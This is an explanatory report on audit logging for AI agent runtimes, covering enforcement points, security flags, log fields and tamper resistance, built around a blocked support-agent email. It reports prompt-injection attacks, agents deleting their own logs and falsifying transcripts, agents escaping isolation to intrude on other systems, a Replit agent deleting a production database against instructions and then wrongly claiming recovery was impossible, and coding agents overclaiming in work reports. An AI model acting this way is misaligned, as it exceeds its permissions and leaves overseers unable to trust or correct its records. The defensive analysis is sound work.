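# Audit logging for AI agent runtimes and their security decisions

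## Agent runtimes, security decisions and audit logs

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools, such as a web browser, a customer database or an email account, so that it can carry out tasks. The agent runtime is the program that connects the model to the tools. It sends text to the model, picks the tool requests out of the reply, checks each request against a set of rules, and runs the ones that pass. A security decision is the result of one of these checks (allow, deny, or ask a person), or a change to a rule or marker that affects later checks. An audit log of security decisions helps people work out later what an agent did, what it tried to do, and who allowed it.

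In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which a company needs an audit log. The company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The company needs to know what happened, whether the system followed its policy, and who or what was responsible. In most deployed systems, they write, nobody can answer these questions with confidence.

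### The agent loop

The runtime starts by assembling a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the user's new request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the arguments to run it with. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Codex repeats this until the model replies without a tool call, and a single user request can take hundreds of calls.

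The model only produces text, and a separate program turns that text into actions on the mail server or the database. Every tool call must pass through the enforcement point, the place in the code between the text and the action where the runtime applies its ruling. In each round of the loop, the model proposes a call, the enforcement point checks it, the tool runs, and the result goes back to the model.

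In the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents on its Claude models, the agent loop continues after a tool call is denied. The model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The next call may therefore be a second attempt at the same thing by another route, and a log that keeps only successful calls will make the second attempt look like the first.

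*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues for treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. Training a model to resist manipulation helps, but attackers have repeatedly bypassed such defences, so firm guarantees must come from the code around the model. That code must check every action, be impossible to bypass, and apply the right rules. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, once asked for human approval before running many shell commands that could send data out, but let the network command `ping` run without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file could get the agent to read secret keys and leak them through the address lookup that `ping` performs.

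### Prompt injection and security flags

Those hidden instructions were a prompt injection, which is text that someone plants in material an agent will read so that the model acts on it as though the user had asked. The model receives the user's request, the web page and the customer record as one stream of text, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests thinking of such a system as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can steer it into misusing its authority.

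Attacks of this kind still work. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, from October 2026, describes how the security firm Salt Labs emailed a disguised piece of JavaScript to an account connected to the agent Manus. Manus decoded and ran the script before warning the account's owner that the email looked malicious. A patch has since fixed the vulnerability.

Because planted text cannot be detected reliably, a runtime can instead track what a session has touched. A security flag is a saved mark on a session or a piece of data, such as "has read untrusted content", that restricts later actions. It is a simple form of information flow control, an established technique in which a system labels data and limits where the labelled data may go. With language models the labels have to be crude, because a model mixes all its inputs. Once a web page is in the prompt,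 there is no reliable way to tell which words of the output it influenced, so the cautious choice is to flag the whole session. Flags also block legitimate work, so a runtime may let a person override them.

### A support agent and a blocked email

A company might have a support agent that can read tickets, fetch web pages, query customer records and send email. Under one of its runtime's rules, a session may not send anything to an outside address once it has both read untrusted content and accessed private data.

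1. The agent reads a ticket from a customer whose parcel has gone missing.
2. It fetches the courier's web page, which the ticket links to. The page comes from outside the company, so the runtime raises the flag "untrusted content".
3. It queries the customer's records, and the runtime raises a second flag, "private data".
4. The model proposes an email with the customer's details to an outside address. The enforcement point finds both flags on the session and denies the call.
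5. An operator, the employee who supervises the agent that day, overrides the denial once, for this email only.
6. The email goes out.
7. The process crashes.

The same seven steps could result from normal work or from a theft. The courier may have needed the customer's phone number and everyone may have done their job. Or the page may have contained hidden text with a thief's address, and the operator may have approved the email at the end of a long shift without reading it. To tell which happened, an investigator needs details such as what the page contained, what the operator saw on the screen, and whether the address came from the ticket or the page. The crash also creates a practical problem, because a runtime that restarts from a copy it saved before step 6 has no record that the email was sent and may send it again.

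### Trail, trace, chat history and saved state

An audit record is a structured entry about one event, such as the denial in step 4. The audit trail is the ordered set of those records, which the company keeps as evidence. NIST's *Audit Trail*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, defines the term as a chronological record "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination" of the events around a security-relevant transaction. Most runtimes already keep other data that resembles an audit trail, and it is tempting to use some of that data instead.

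A trace is telemetry that follows one request through the parts of a system, so that engineers can see where the time went or where an error arose. Engineers routinely discard most traces. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling*, part of the documentation of a widely used open telemetry standard, explains that in a high-volume system a sample of 1% or lower can represent the rest very accurately. Such a sample is enough for calculating averages, but if the sampler picks 1% of sessions at random as they start, there is a 99% chance that no trace of the blocked email exists. A sampler can also wait and keep every trace that contains an error, but it may still drop the trace of an approved email that was sent normally. The same documentation advises against sampling where regulation prohibits dropping data.

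The chat history, the running list of messages and tool results that the runtime feeds back to the model, is a more plausible substitute for an audit log, but it is kept so the model can continue working and may not remain complete. When it outgrows the context window, the most text the model can handle at once, the runtime compacts it. In Anthropic's SDK, a summary replaces the older messages, and specific instructions from early in the session may not survive. In Codex, according to Bolin, the shortened history includes an encrypted item that preserves the model's understanding of the conversation but can't be understood by someone reading the file. A developer can archive the full transcript before it is compacted. That transcript would still show only that the model received a rejection in step 4, and not necessarily which rule and flags produced it or which employee overrode it in step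 5.

Saved state is whatever the runtime needs on disk to resume: the chat history, the current flags and any pending approvals. A checkpoint is one saved copy of it. State describes the present, and each save can overwrite the last, so after step 6 it may correctly show that no override is outstanding but contain no record of who granted one. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, class session history and log files as ephemeral, meaning that a runtime can delete them at the end of the loop and still do its basic work. This accurately describes how runtimes operate, but it is a problem for auditing because an agent can run normally without keeping any evidence of what it did.

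The audit ledger in OpenClaw, a popular open-source runtime, falls between a trail and a trace. It records which agent ran, which tools it used and how each action ended, but never the arguments or the results, so it could show that the email tool ran in step 6 but not what the email contained. Records pass through a queue that can drop them when it fills up, and they expire after 30 days. OpenClaw's *Audit history* states, "Absence of a row proves nothing", and directs anyone who needs a lossless archive for compliance to an external system.

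### What the trail is for, and who might falsify it

The least demanding use of an audit trail is detecting trouble while someone can still stop it. A denied email followed within seconds by a nearly identical one should trigger an alert, and alerting still mostly works if the log loses an occasional record. Reconstructing an incident requires a more complete log. Nian and colleagues describe a version of their email case in which the log shows the database query and the sent email, but omits that a policy check blocked a first attempt, that the agent retried with modified content, and that a person approved the retry. An auditor with that log cannot tell whether the run was clean or the agent worked around the policy.

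The remaining use of audit logs is to prove to a third party, such as the customer, a regulator or a court, what happened. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the principle that an agent's decisions and actions stay reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties. Verification is the hard part because the third party has to rely on a record that somebody else kept. TechTarget's guide for corporate security chiefs, *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, therefore requires any log used for legal compliance to be immutable.

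At least four parties might falsify the record, and they have access to different things. An outside attacker who planted text on the courier's page would want to delete step 2 from the record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) presents tamper-resistant logging as the remedy for an attacker who compromises an agent and then erases the evidence.

The agent may also erase the log, if injected text includes an instruction to do so and one of the agent's tools can write to the file. According to the same survey, NIST's cybersecurity centre has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves. The risk does not depend on injected text. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which agents in internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face,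 a company that hosts AI models.

An insider with write access to the database can edit a log record without hacking anything. The operator who approved the email in step 5, for example, might want to remove the denial in step 4 or record a better reason for the override. The hardest case is the company that runs the whole system, because it controls the machines, the backups and the administrators, and after a leak it may want a log that shows no denial. A hash chain, in which each record contains a fingerprint of the one before, exposes an edit if the later fingerprints aren't updated to match, but whoever controls the log can recompute the entire chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design that moves authorisation and logging off the agent's own machine. In that design, if a privileged user rewrites the full log table, the change can be detected only by comparing the table with a fingerprint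 stored somewhere else.

### Logs that agents can overwrite

Many current agents would not stop even the simplest of these falsifications. In spring 2026, Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw). They found that most agents keep a simple JSON log (a text file of structured entries) that a malicious tool or add-on can overwrite. Operating systems can prevent this, for example with a Linux setting that lets programs add to a file but not change its existing contents. NemoClaw had partial log protection and the other three had none. To test the agents, the researchers sent each one a secret over chat, which was recorded in the session log, and then simply asked it to delete the log's contents. This worked within three tries on OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but not on Nanobot. The problem was not limited to one model, since deletion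 succeeded in seven of eight combinations when the researchers ran OpenClaw and IronClaw on four different models, including GPT-5.5.

The study used recommended default settings and left out coding agents, whose makers usually control the environment more tightly. But Claude Code's transcripts are not much better protected. Anthropic says they are stored in plaintext, protected only by operating-system file permissions, and deleted after 30 days by default. OpenClaw keeps its audit ledger in the same database as the rest of its shared state, and its *Secrets, storage, and logs* advises users to treat access to the disk as the trust boundary. That advice helps against other people with accounts on the machine but does little against the agent, because its shell tool, unless sandboxed, will often run under the same account as the runtime that writes the log.

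## What the audit trail must record

Protecting a log from tampering achieves little if the log omits the relevant event. An agent runtime has to record more than tool calls, because each security decision depends on what happened earlier in the session and sometimes on someone outside the conversation.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype audit system for agents that run for hours or days. The paper argues that harm usually comes from a sequence of actions, so an investigator needs to know what the agent retrieved, which rule the software checked, which person it consulted and where the command ran. It therefore counts approval decisions and requests to other agents as actions, along with ordinary tool calls.

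### The events to record

Existing tools cover part of this. Elastic, which makes search and logging software, publishes a script that logs the activity of the coding agent Cursor. The script runs when a conversation starts or ends, before and after a shell command or a call to an external tool, when a tool call succeeds or fails, when the agent reads or edits a file, and when a sub-agent (an extra agent that takes on part of the task) starts or finishes. These events cover the agent's activity well, but there is no separate event for a person's approval, a change to a security flag or an edit to the policy.

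A runtime that makes security decisions should record at least these events:

- each tool call that it allows, denies or escalates to a person
- each approval request and the person's answer, including a refusal or no answer at all
- each security flag that the runtime or a person raises or lowers
- each change to the policy or configuration, including the settings of the log itself
- each delegation of work to another agent
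- each start, stop and recovery of the runtime

Records of starts, stops and recoveries help explain gaps in the audit trail. When the support agent's process crashes in step 7, it can't write a stop record. If the next entry is an ordinary tool call an hour later, an investigator can't tell whether the agent was idle, had crashed or was running with its logging switched off. A recovery record settles this if it shows that the previous run ended without a stop record and which saved copy the new run started from.

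Some agents need only part of this record. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* suggests a higher standard of evidence for agents that can move money, modify records, send external messages or reach production systems than for one that summarises public documents. The support agent sends external messages and reads customer records, so it should meet the higher standard.

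### Denials and flag changes

The audit trail must record denied calls, even though they have no effect outside the runtime. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents illustrates why. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Fortune (2026) reported that most of them failed and led nowhere, but together they gradually opened a path. A log of successful actions alone would have left out the attempts through which the agents found the few steps that worked.

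A recorded denial exposes a retry by another route and also helps the company defend itself. In step 4, the runtime did what the policy required, but the company can't show that without a record.

Flag changes matter because the runtime's ruling depends on the flags as much as on the call. It may allow an email, then deny an identical one after the session has read a web page. Suppose an investigator finds an allowed email in a session that had already read the courier's page and the customer's records. A bug may have kept the runtime from raising a flag, an employee may have lowered one, or management may have changed the rule. Different people are responsible in each case, and the investigator can't tell which case it was unless the trail records flag and policy changes.

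Lowering a flag can also have a wider effect than overriding a denial. The operator's override in step 5 covers one email. If the operator had lowered the "untrusted content" flag for the whole session, every later email would have passed the rule, and the log would show each one as a routine approval by the runtime. Lowering the flag involves no tool call, so a log that records only tool calls would miss it.

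### The eight fields of the Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event eight fields: intent, policy evaluation, human approval, execution, effects, context provenance, code provenance and delegation provenance. In many events, some fields are empty. The support agent's blocked email shows what an investigator loses when the record lacks a field entirely.

The intent field records the tool name and arguments that the model proposed. Despite the field's name, it doesn't record why the model proposed them. The tool never ran for the denied email in step 4, so the address and text are recorded only here. Without this field, the investigator would know that the runtime blocked an email but couldn't tell whether it was addressed to the courier or to a thief.

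The policy evaluation field records which automatic checks ran on the proposal, what each returned, and which policy version was in force. Without it, nobody can establish why the runtime refused the email or whether it should have. The version matters because a company may well rewrite the rule after an incident, and an auditor who judges the earlier denial by the new rule could reach the wrong conclusion.

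Infosecurity Magazine also recommends recording the "relevant inputs" to the decision, which here are the two flags. The Flight Recorder has no separate field for flags, so a runtime that uses them should record them with the policy evaluation. The magazine also recommends that a policy layer make and record the ruling, rather than leaving this to the model's reasoning. That seems right, because text planted on the courier's page could influence the model's account of the denial as easily as it influenced the email.

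The audit trail must record human approval, which explains why the email denied at step 4 was sent at step 6. Without it, an investigator can't tell who let the email through or what that person knew. The Flight Recorder stores the approver's identity, the time and the prompt on the approver's screen. The prompt matters because approving "Send email to courier?" is a different decision from approving the email after seeing the full address and both flags. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that production systems add a cryptographic signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action, because anyone who can write to the log can type a name into a text field.

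The execution field records the exact command or request that the runtime dispatched, and the effects field records the observable outcome, such as a return value, a change in stored data or an error. If the execution field is missing, the investigator can't check whether the email that went out was the one the operator approved. If the effects field is missing, nobody knows after the crash whether the mail server accepted the message, so the company can't decide whether to send it again or whether it has a disclosure to report. The effects field leaves out the agent's interpretation of the outcome, so the agent's closing report that it sent the email doesn't count. Even the server's acceptance doesn't establish that anyone received or read the email.

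Context provenance records which documents the agent retrieved, which earlier tool outputs it used, and whether it was working in a test environment or on live systems. Here, an investigator would use it to find where the address came from. The courier's page may change by the next day, so the record includes a hash of each retrieved source, which is a short fingerprint computed from its content. The page can't be recovered from the hash, so the investigator also needs a saved copy. They can use the hash to confirm that the copy matches what the agent read, then search it for the address.

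Finding the address on the page would still not prove that the page caused the email. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) studied tool-using agents in ten combinations of model and surrounding software, and found that agents may still act when researchers withhold the decisive evidence. An agent can therefore have a good reason for an action in its context without relying on it. The study measured observable support for an action, not what the model relied on internally. Infosecurity Magazine asks for provenance records that show whether an input influenced a decision, but a runtime cannot observe this. It can record what the prompt contained, and the investigator has to argue whether that content influenced the decision.

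Code provenance consists of hashes of the agent program, the wrappers around its tools, and any skills or packages it had loaded. Without them, the company can't show that the software that handled the email was the version it had reviewed. An altered email add-on could copy every message to a hidden recipient while the model's proposal and the policy check both looked normal. The hashes also help trace accidental faults, because an update may have replaced the faulty code by the time a complaint arrives.

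Delegation provenance records which agent requested the work, where the request appears in that agent's log, and how much authority came with it. The support agent works alone, so the field would be empty in this case. But suppose that after the denial it had asked a separate mailing agent to send the message. The mailing agent's session has never touched the courier's page or the customer database, so its runtime would allow the email unless flags travel with the request. The mailing agent's log would then contain an ordinary message and no sign that another agent had just failed to send it. When the two agents belong to different companies, Bindschaedler and colleagues want a signed token that specifies the scope of the authority, so that an outsider can confirm the delegation.

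The audit trail must record delegation provenance and context provenance separately. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* represents them as two graphs, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where information came from and where it may flow. In a well-designed system, authority only narrows as it passes along the first graph. For the email, authority leads back through the agent to the company that deployed it and the customer who asked for help, while the information may lead back to a web page. The courier's page can supply a phone number, but a request for one on that page carries no authority, and the runtime needs both graphs to distinguish these cases.

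The eight fields omit the access the agent had. Infosecurity Magazine calls for recording the agent's permissions, usable tools and access token scopes at the time of the action, along with a unique identity and a named owner for each agent. If the support agent sends email through an account it shares with other programs, the mail server's log will identify only the account. A record of the credentials would also show whether the agent could have sent the email by a route the policy didn't cover.

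### The proposed call and the executed call

The log should store both the intent and execution fields, even though they will be identical in most records. An operator may edit the email on an approval screen before releasing it, or a tool wrapper may fill in a default sender or turn a customer number into an address. If the operator deleted the customer's phone number before approving the message, an auditor who saw only the proposed call might conclude that the company disclosed the number, while one who saw only the executed call would not know that the model had tried to.

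The record can also differ from what ran because an agent falsified it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined from the July incident. In those parts, the recorded command was not the one that ran. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, but it shows that a copy of the model's output is evidence only of what the model proposed. The software that dispatches the call therefore has to supply the execution field.

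Recording proposals and executions separately makes it possible to check one against the other. A proposal with no execution should have a denial, an unanswered approval request or a crash to explain it. If the mail server has a message that matches no proposal in the runtime's log, something probably sent it without passing through the enforcement point.

### Whether to record the model's reasoning

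Many models write intermediate text, known as a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave these traces out of the Flight Recorder. They write that reasoning traces vary between model providers and versions and raise concerns about privacy and intellectual property, and that a provider's contract may prohibit logging them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus instead recommends that developers of agents log reasoning traces, including how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions.

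Some arguments for excluding traces are stronger than others. Instability is a weak reason not to store them, since saved text doesn't change, but a better reason not to build searches or alerts on them, since these may stop working when the model changes. Privacy is a real concern, but the intent field already contains the customer's details in the email body, and the Flight Recorder can encrypt event contents. A contractual ban is a stronger reason. Commercial sensitivity affected even METR's investigation, for which OpenAI limited raw reasoning excerpts to thirty on intellectual-property grounds and had METR paraphrase others.

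The same investigation is also the best argument for keeping the traces. Hugging Face concluded from logs of the agents' actions that they were trying to steal the solutions to a benchmark. METR had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and concluded that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. The actions alone fit both explanations, just as the support agent's seven steps fit both normal work and a theft.

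This argument works only if the stated reasoning is connected to the action, and the research on that is mixed. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov et al., 2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Before the model had written any reasoning, the classifier predicted whether it would call a tool. It scored above 90% for both models on two benchmarks, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

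The researchers also tested whether the early signal influences the decision as well as predicting it. They took the average activations from cases where the model went on to call a tool, subtracted the average from cases where it did not, and added a multiple of the difference while the model was running. This reversed up to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the size of the multiple. A comparison vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none.

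The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unmodified model explained that it couldn't play music. With the intervention, the model reasoned that the correct response was to set the volume to 100, and did so. An investigator reading that trace would find a fluent explanation that omitted the actual cause, the intervention. Both models are far smaller than the ones companies use for serious agent work, so the percentages may not apply to those larger models.

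Other experiments show that an agent's written reasoning can affect its choices. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents in a simple grid world and found that editing their written reasoning strongly changed which action they preferred. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that the causal role of the reasoning depends on the task's difficulty. It also cites earlier work in which reasoning models mentioned a planted hint in less than 20% of the cases where they had relied on it.

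That last figure matters for prompt injection because an instruction hidden on a web page is a kind of planted hint. The absence of the courier's page from the support agent's trace is therefore poor evidence that the page had no influence. If the trace does mention an address on the page, the investigator has a valuable lead to check against the saved copy.

An agent's explanation after the event is weaker still. TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mondoo, discusses a coding agent that deleted the production database of the company PocketOS in April 2026. The agent later said that it had guessed, failed to verify its assumptions and acted without authorisation, but it did not identify which assumption or instruction led to the deletion.

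On balance, a company should keep reasoning traces where its contracts allow, but store them apart from the records of rulings and use them as leads. Even without the trace, the eight fields can establish what the model requested, what the runtime ruled and what ran. An investigator has little other evidence of why the model made the request, but should expect the trace to be wrong or incomplete sometimes.

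### Searching the records

Separate fields also make it easier to find the relevant event among thousands. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by planting failures in synthetic agent logs and running queries an investigator might use. They compared keyword searches of plain JSON logs with queries of versions that had structured fields, and measured precision, the share of returned records that were relevant.

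In a prompt-injection scenario, one query looked for a particular guardrail check. A text search of the plain log for "policy_eval" or "guardrail" returned 79 records, one of them correct, for a precision of 0.013. A structured query for the rule's name in the appropriate field returned only the correct record, for a precision of 1.0. Another query checked whether the agent had delegated a destructive action. Searching for "delegation" returned all 13 delegation events, one of them correct, for a precision of 0.077, while following the pointer from the action to its parent event gave 1.0. The plain log scored zero on a query for the whole chain of events from the poisoned document to the harm.

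The failure on the causal chain is probably the most important of these results. Reading 79 records to find the right one is tedious but possible, whereas an investigator may not be able to recover links that nobody recorded. The version with structured fields but no tamper protection already scored 1.0 on all five queries in this scenario, so the improvement came from the structure, not the cryptography.

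The test favoured the Flight Recorder in several ways. The events were synthetic, and the paper used its own queries instead of having independent investigators work on real incidents. The paper acknowledges that plain JSON is a weak baseline compared with a mature audit system, and that part of the gain comes from the search software. The guardrail comparison also looks uneven, because the structured query named the specific rule while the text search used generic words. A text search for the rule's name might have done much better. The results support recording the links between events, but the gap between 0.013 and 1.0 is not a good estimate of what a company would gain over its existing logging product.

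Hugging Face's investigation in July was a less tidy test on real records. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Hugging Face, 2026) describes it in detail, and Schneier (2026) quotes that report's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The investigators recovered some of the agent's own logs from an outside server it had used and matched them with Hugging Face's platform logs. This gave them about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 clusters over four and a half days. The total covers only what they could recover, so the true number may be higher.

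The investigators had to do this matching afterward, with records that nobody had designed to fit together. A company that runs its own agents can make the matching much easier, for example by having the support agent's runtime and the mail server record the same message identifier. Connecting the approval in step 5 to the email in step 6 then takes one lookup.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company used language models to analyse the log, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial hosted models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in the log from leaving its systems. Hugging Face advises others to choose and vet such a model before an incident.

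METR had over a thousand very long transcripts, so it gave most of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as "often-unreliable". People need to be able to check what such agents report, so each record needs a stable identifier that an agent can cite. For example, if an agent reports that the operator approved an email to an address from a courier's page, a person can use the cited identifiers to open the approval, the email and the saved page and check the claim.

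## Where in the runtime the record is made

A company can record the support agent's email at five points: in the model's own report, in the agent framework (the code that runs the loop and passes messages between model and tools), at the enforcement point, in the operating system, and at the service that receives the message. Each record is partial, and the people who could falsify it differ from point to point.

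| Capture point | What it can record | What it misses | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own account | The model's description of its actions | What actually ran | The model, or anyone who plants text in its prompt |
| Agent framework | Prompts, replies and tool results | Whatever it discards, and actions outside its tools | Whoever controls its code, its add-ons or its files |
| Enforcement point | The proposed call, the flags, the rule and the ruling | Calls that take another route, and events after dispatch | Its administrators, or an intruder on its machine |
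| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, connections opened | The purpose of an operation and the rule that applied | Anyone with administrator rights on the machine |
| Receiving service | The message that arrived | Denied calls, approvals and often which agent sent it | The service's operator |

### The model's own account

The easiest record to make is the report an agent writes about its own work. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a service that builds software from plain-language requests, deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to change anything without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion, and Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because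 it had destroyed every version of the database.

The agent was wrong. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July, which says the rollback did work. Fortune reports that he recovered the data manually, so the accounts differ on the method but agree that the data was recovered. They all rest on Lemkin's word, though he was so critical of the product that he had little reason to invent a success for it. SaaStr adds that the agent's false claim nearly prevented the recovery, and that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollback.

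The agent also said it had panicked when database queries came back empty. SaaStr's account repeats this as the cause, but the explanation came from the agent, as did the claim about the rollback. The database platform's list of stored backups would have been much better evidence of whether recovery was possible.

Wrong reports are common in ordinary work too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions against the tool records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, each small enough to fit in the model's context window. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those runs, the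 final report claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap.

Better tool messages can prevent some of these errors. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a tool failed, agents asserted a value the tool had not returned, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended mostly on whether the tool's response signalled the failure, and adding one sentence that named a failure state cut it by an order of magnitude. A runtime should report failures to the model explicitly. Even so, the model's information about a failure comes from the runtime, so its report can't serve as a check on the runtime.

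### The agent framework

The framework handles every prompt, reply and tool result, so its log can be far more detailed than the model's report. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen frameworks and found that in each one, only the framework itself wrote the record. Three kept an append-only log, but none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a model from another vendor also found no exception.

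These logs can lose events even when no one attacks them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding framework, accepts one tool call per turn. If a model sends several at once, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor its own rejection. It treats some calls with invalid arguments the same way. Dai and colleagues found tool calls missing from 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. If the support agent's framework did this and the model tried to email the customer's details to two addresses at once, the log would show only the later, single attempt.

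A hash chain wouldn't fix this. The researchers added one to another framework, aider, and then made aider omit a model reply from 14 records and insert an invented sentence into 14 others. All 28 records still passed verification, because a hash chain detects only changes made after the framework writes a record.

Careful reading is not much better. In a test with one small alteration in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. A panel of human readers flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

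### The enforcement point

The component that makes the ruling should record it. When the enforcement point denies the email in step 4, it has the proposed text, both flags and the current rule in memory. Any other component would depend on a message from the enforcement point, which could arrive late or not at all. The mail server can't record the denial, since a denied email never reaches it.

It also helps if the same code returns the ruling and writes the record, because then a developer can't add a new tool and forget to log it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that every decision should produce evidence "as a structural property, not as a logging discipline". It calls the resulting record complete by construction, though the record omits any call that never reaches a decision.

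NVIDIA's *Sandbox Logging* describes how OpenShell, a runtime that runs agents in a sandbox and controls their network access, logs its policy decisions. A typical denial record includes the program that tried to connect, the destination and the reason, such as the lack of a matching policy. When the policy changes, OpenShell logs a hash of the new version. Its supervisor, the component that controls the sandbox, keeps the log in a file system separate from the agent's workload.

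NVIDIA's OpenShell writes its log files without making network traffic wait, and its technical documentation states that it can drop events under pressure. It can therefore enforce a rule correctly but leave no record of the decision. NVIDIA's product page *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions* (2026) nevertheless promises a logged decision for every outbound connection attempt. The alternative to dropping events is to delay or refuse calls when the log cannot keep up.

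Solace's *Managing Audit and Compliance* describes Agent Mesh, a runtime in which agents can delegate work to one another. Agent Mesh records each access decision separately from the execution of the tool. It logs refusals as warnings and permissions at the more detailed "debug" level, and the same threshold applies to audit records and ordinary logs. A company that discards debug messages would therefore keep the refusals and the records of tools that ran, but lose the decisions that allowed those tools to run. An administrator can also switch off audit logging for a component while its access rules stay in force.

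Like OpenClaw's ledger, Agent Mesh's audit records leave out tool arguments, which Agent Mesh does to protect personal data. Nian and colleagues distinguish coverage (an action appears in the log) from fidelity (the log has enough fields to reconstruct the action). Agent Mesh's records therefore cover tool calls, but with little fidelity.

The enforcement point also needs protection from the agent. Pirch and colleagues compare the runtime to an operating system's kernel, which controls programs' access to files and devices. But in all four agents they studied, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed input. An attacker who takes over the input code may therefore be able to change the access rules and the log. Running the enforcement point in a separate process with its own account, or better, on a separate machine, makes this harder.

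Even a well-isolated enforcement point can't record a call that bypasses it, and a bug in it can affect both the ruling and the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that once an attacker controls the recorder's machine, their system can't guarantee that new entries are true. A company therefore needs a second record from a component that the enforcement point and its administrators don't control.

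### The operating system and the receiving service

The operating system can record actions that bypass the agent's tools. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel, to follow every process the agent starts, directly or indirectly. If the support agent ran a script that contacted a mail server directly, the email tool's log would be empty, but the operating system could record the script and its connection.

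Records of low-level operations can't easily show what those operations mean. *AgentSight* describes a "semantic gap" between an agent's intent and its low-level operations. A connection to a mail server may look the same whether the message contains a delivery date or a customer list. *What to Log for AI Agent Activity* (Ben Naim, 2026) makes a similar point about cloud providers' audit logs, which record that an agent's account called a model but not the prompt that led to the call. The limitation is real, although Ben Naim works for a vendor of agent monitoring software.

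A low-level record can expose a falsehood that appears in all the others. Dai and colleagues altered a framework so that it reported failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in its own log. A separate log of the traffic with the model contained the same false result. A process log, however, included the exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure, and this showed the true result in all 11 runs where tests had failed.

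The receiving service has the best evidence of what left the company. For the email in step 6, the mail server records the recipient, the time and usually the message itself, but not the flags, the denial or the operator's decision. Its record is also not independent if one administrator controls both the company's mail server and its agent runtime, because that person can change both records to match.

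Some designs have the receiving service sign a receipt for each action. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes such receipts and their main weakness, which is that a log operator can withhold some of them. If the operator returns only ten of twenty receipts, every cryptographic check on those ten will still pass. To guard against this, the owner can download the whole log and search it locally, or have the service send each receipt to several independent logs.

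### Why an intact log can be incomplete

A log has integrity if its records are unchanged, and it is complete if it contains every event it should. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as a non-goal of the Flight Recorder, which protects only the events that reach it.

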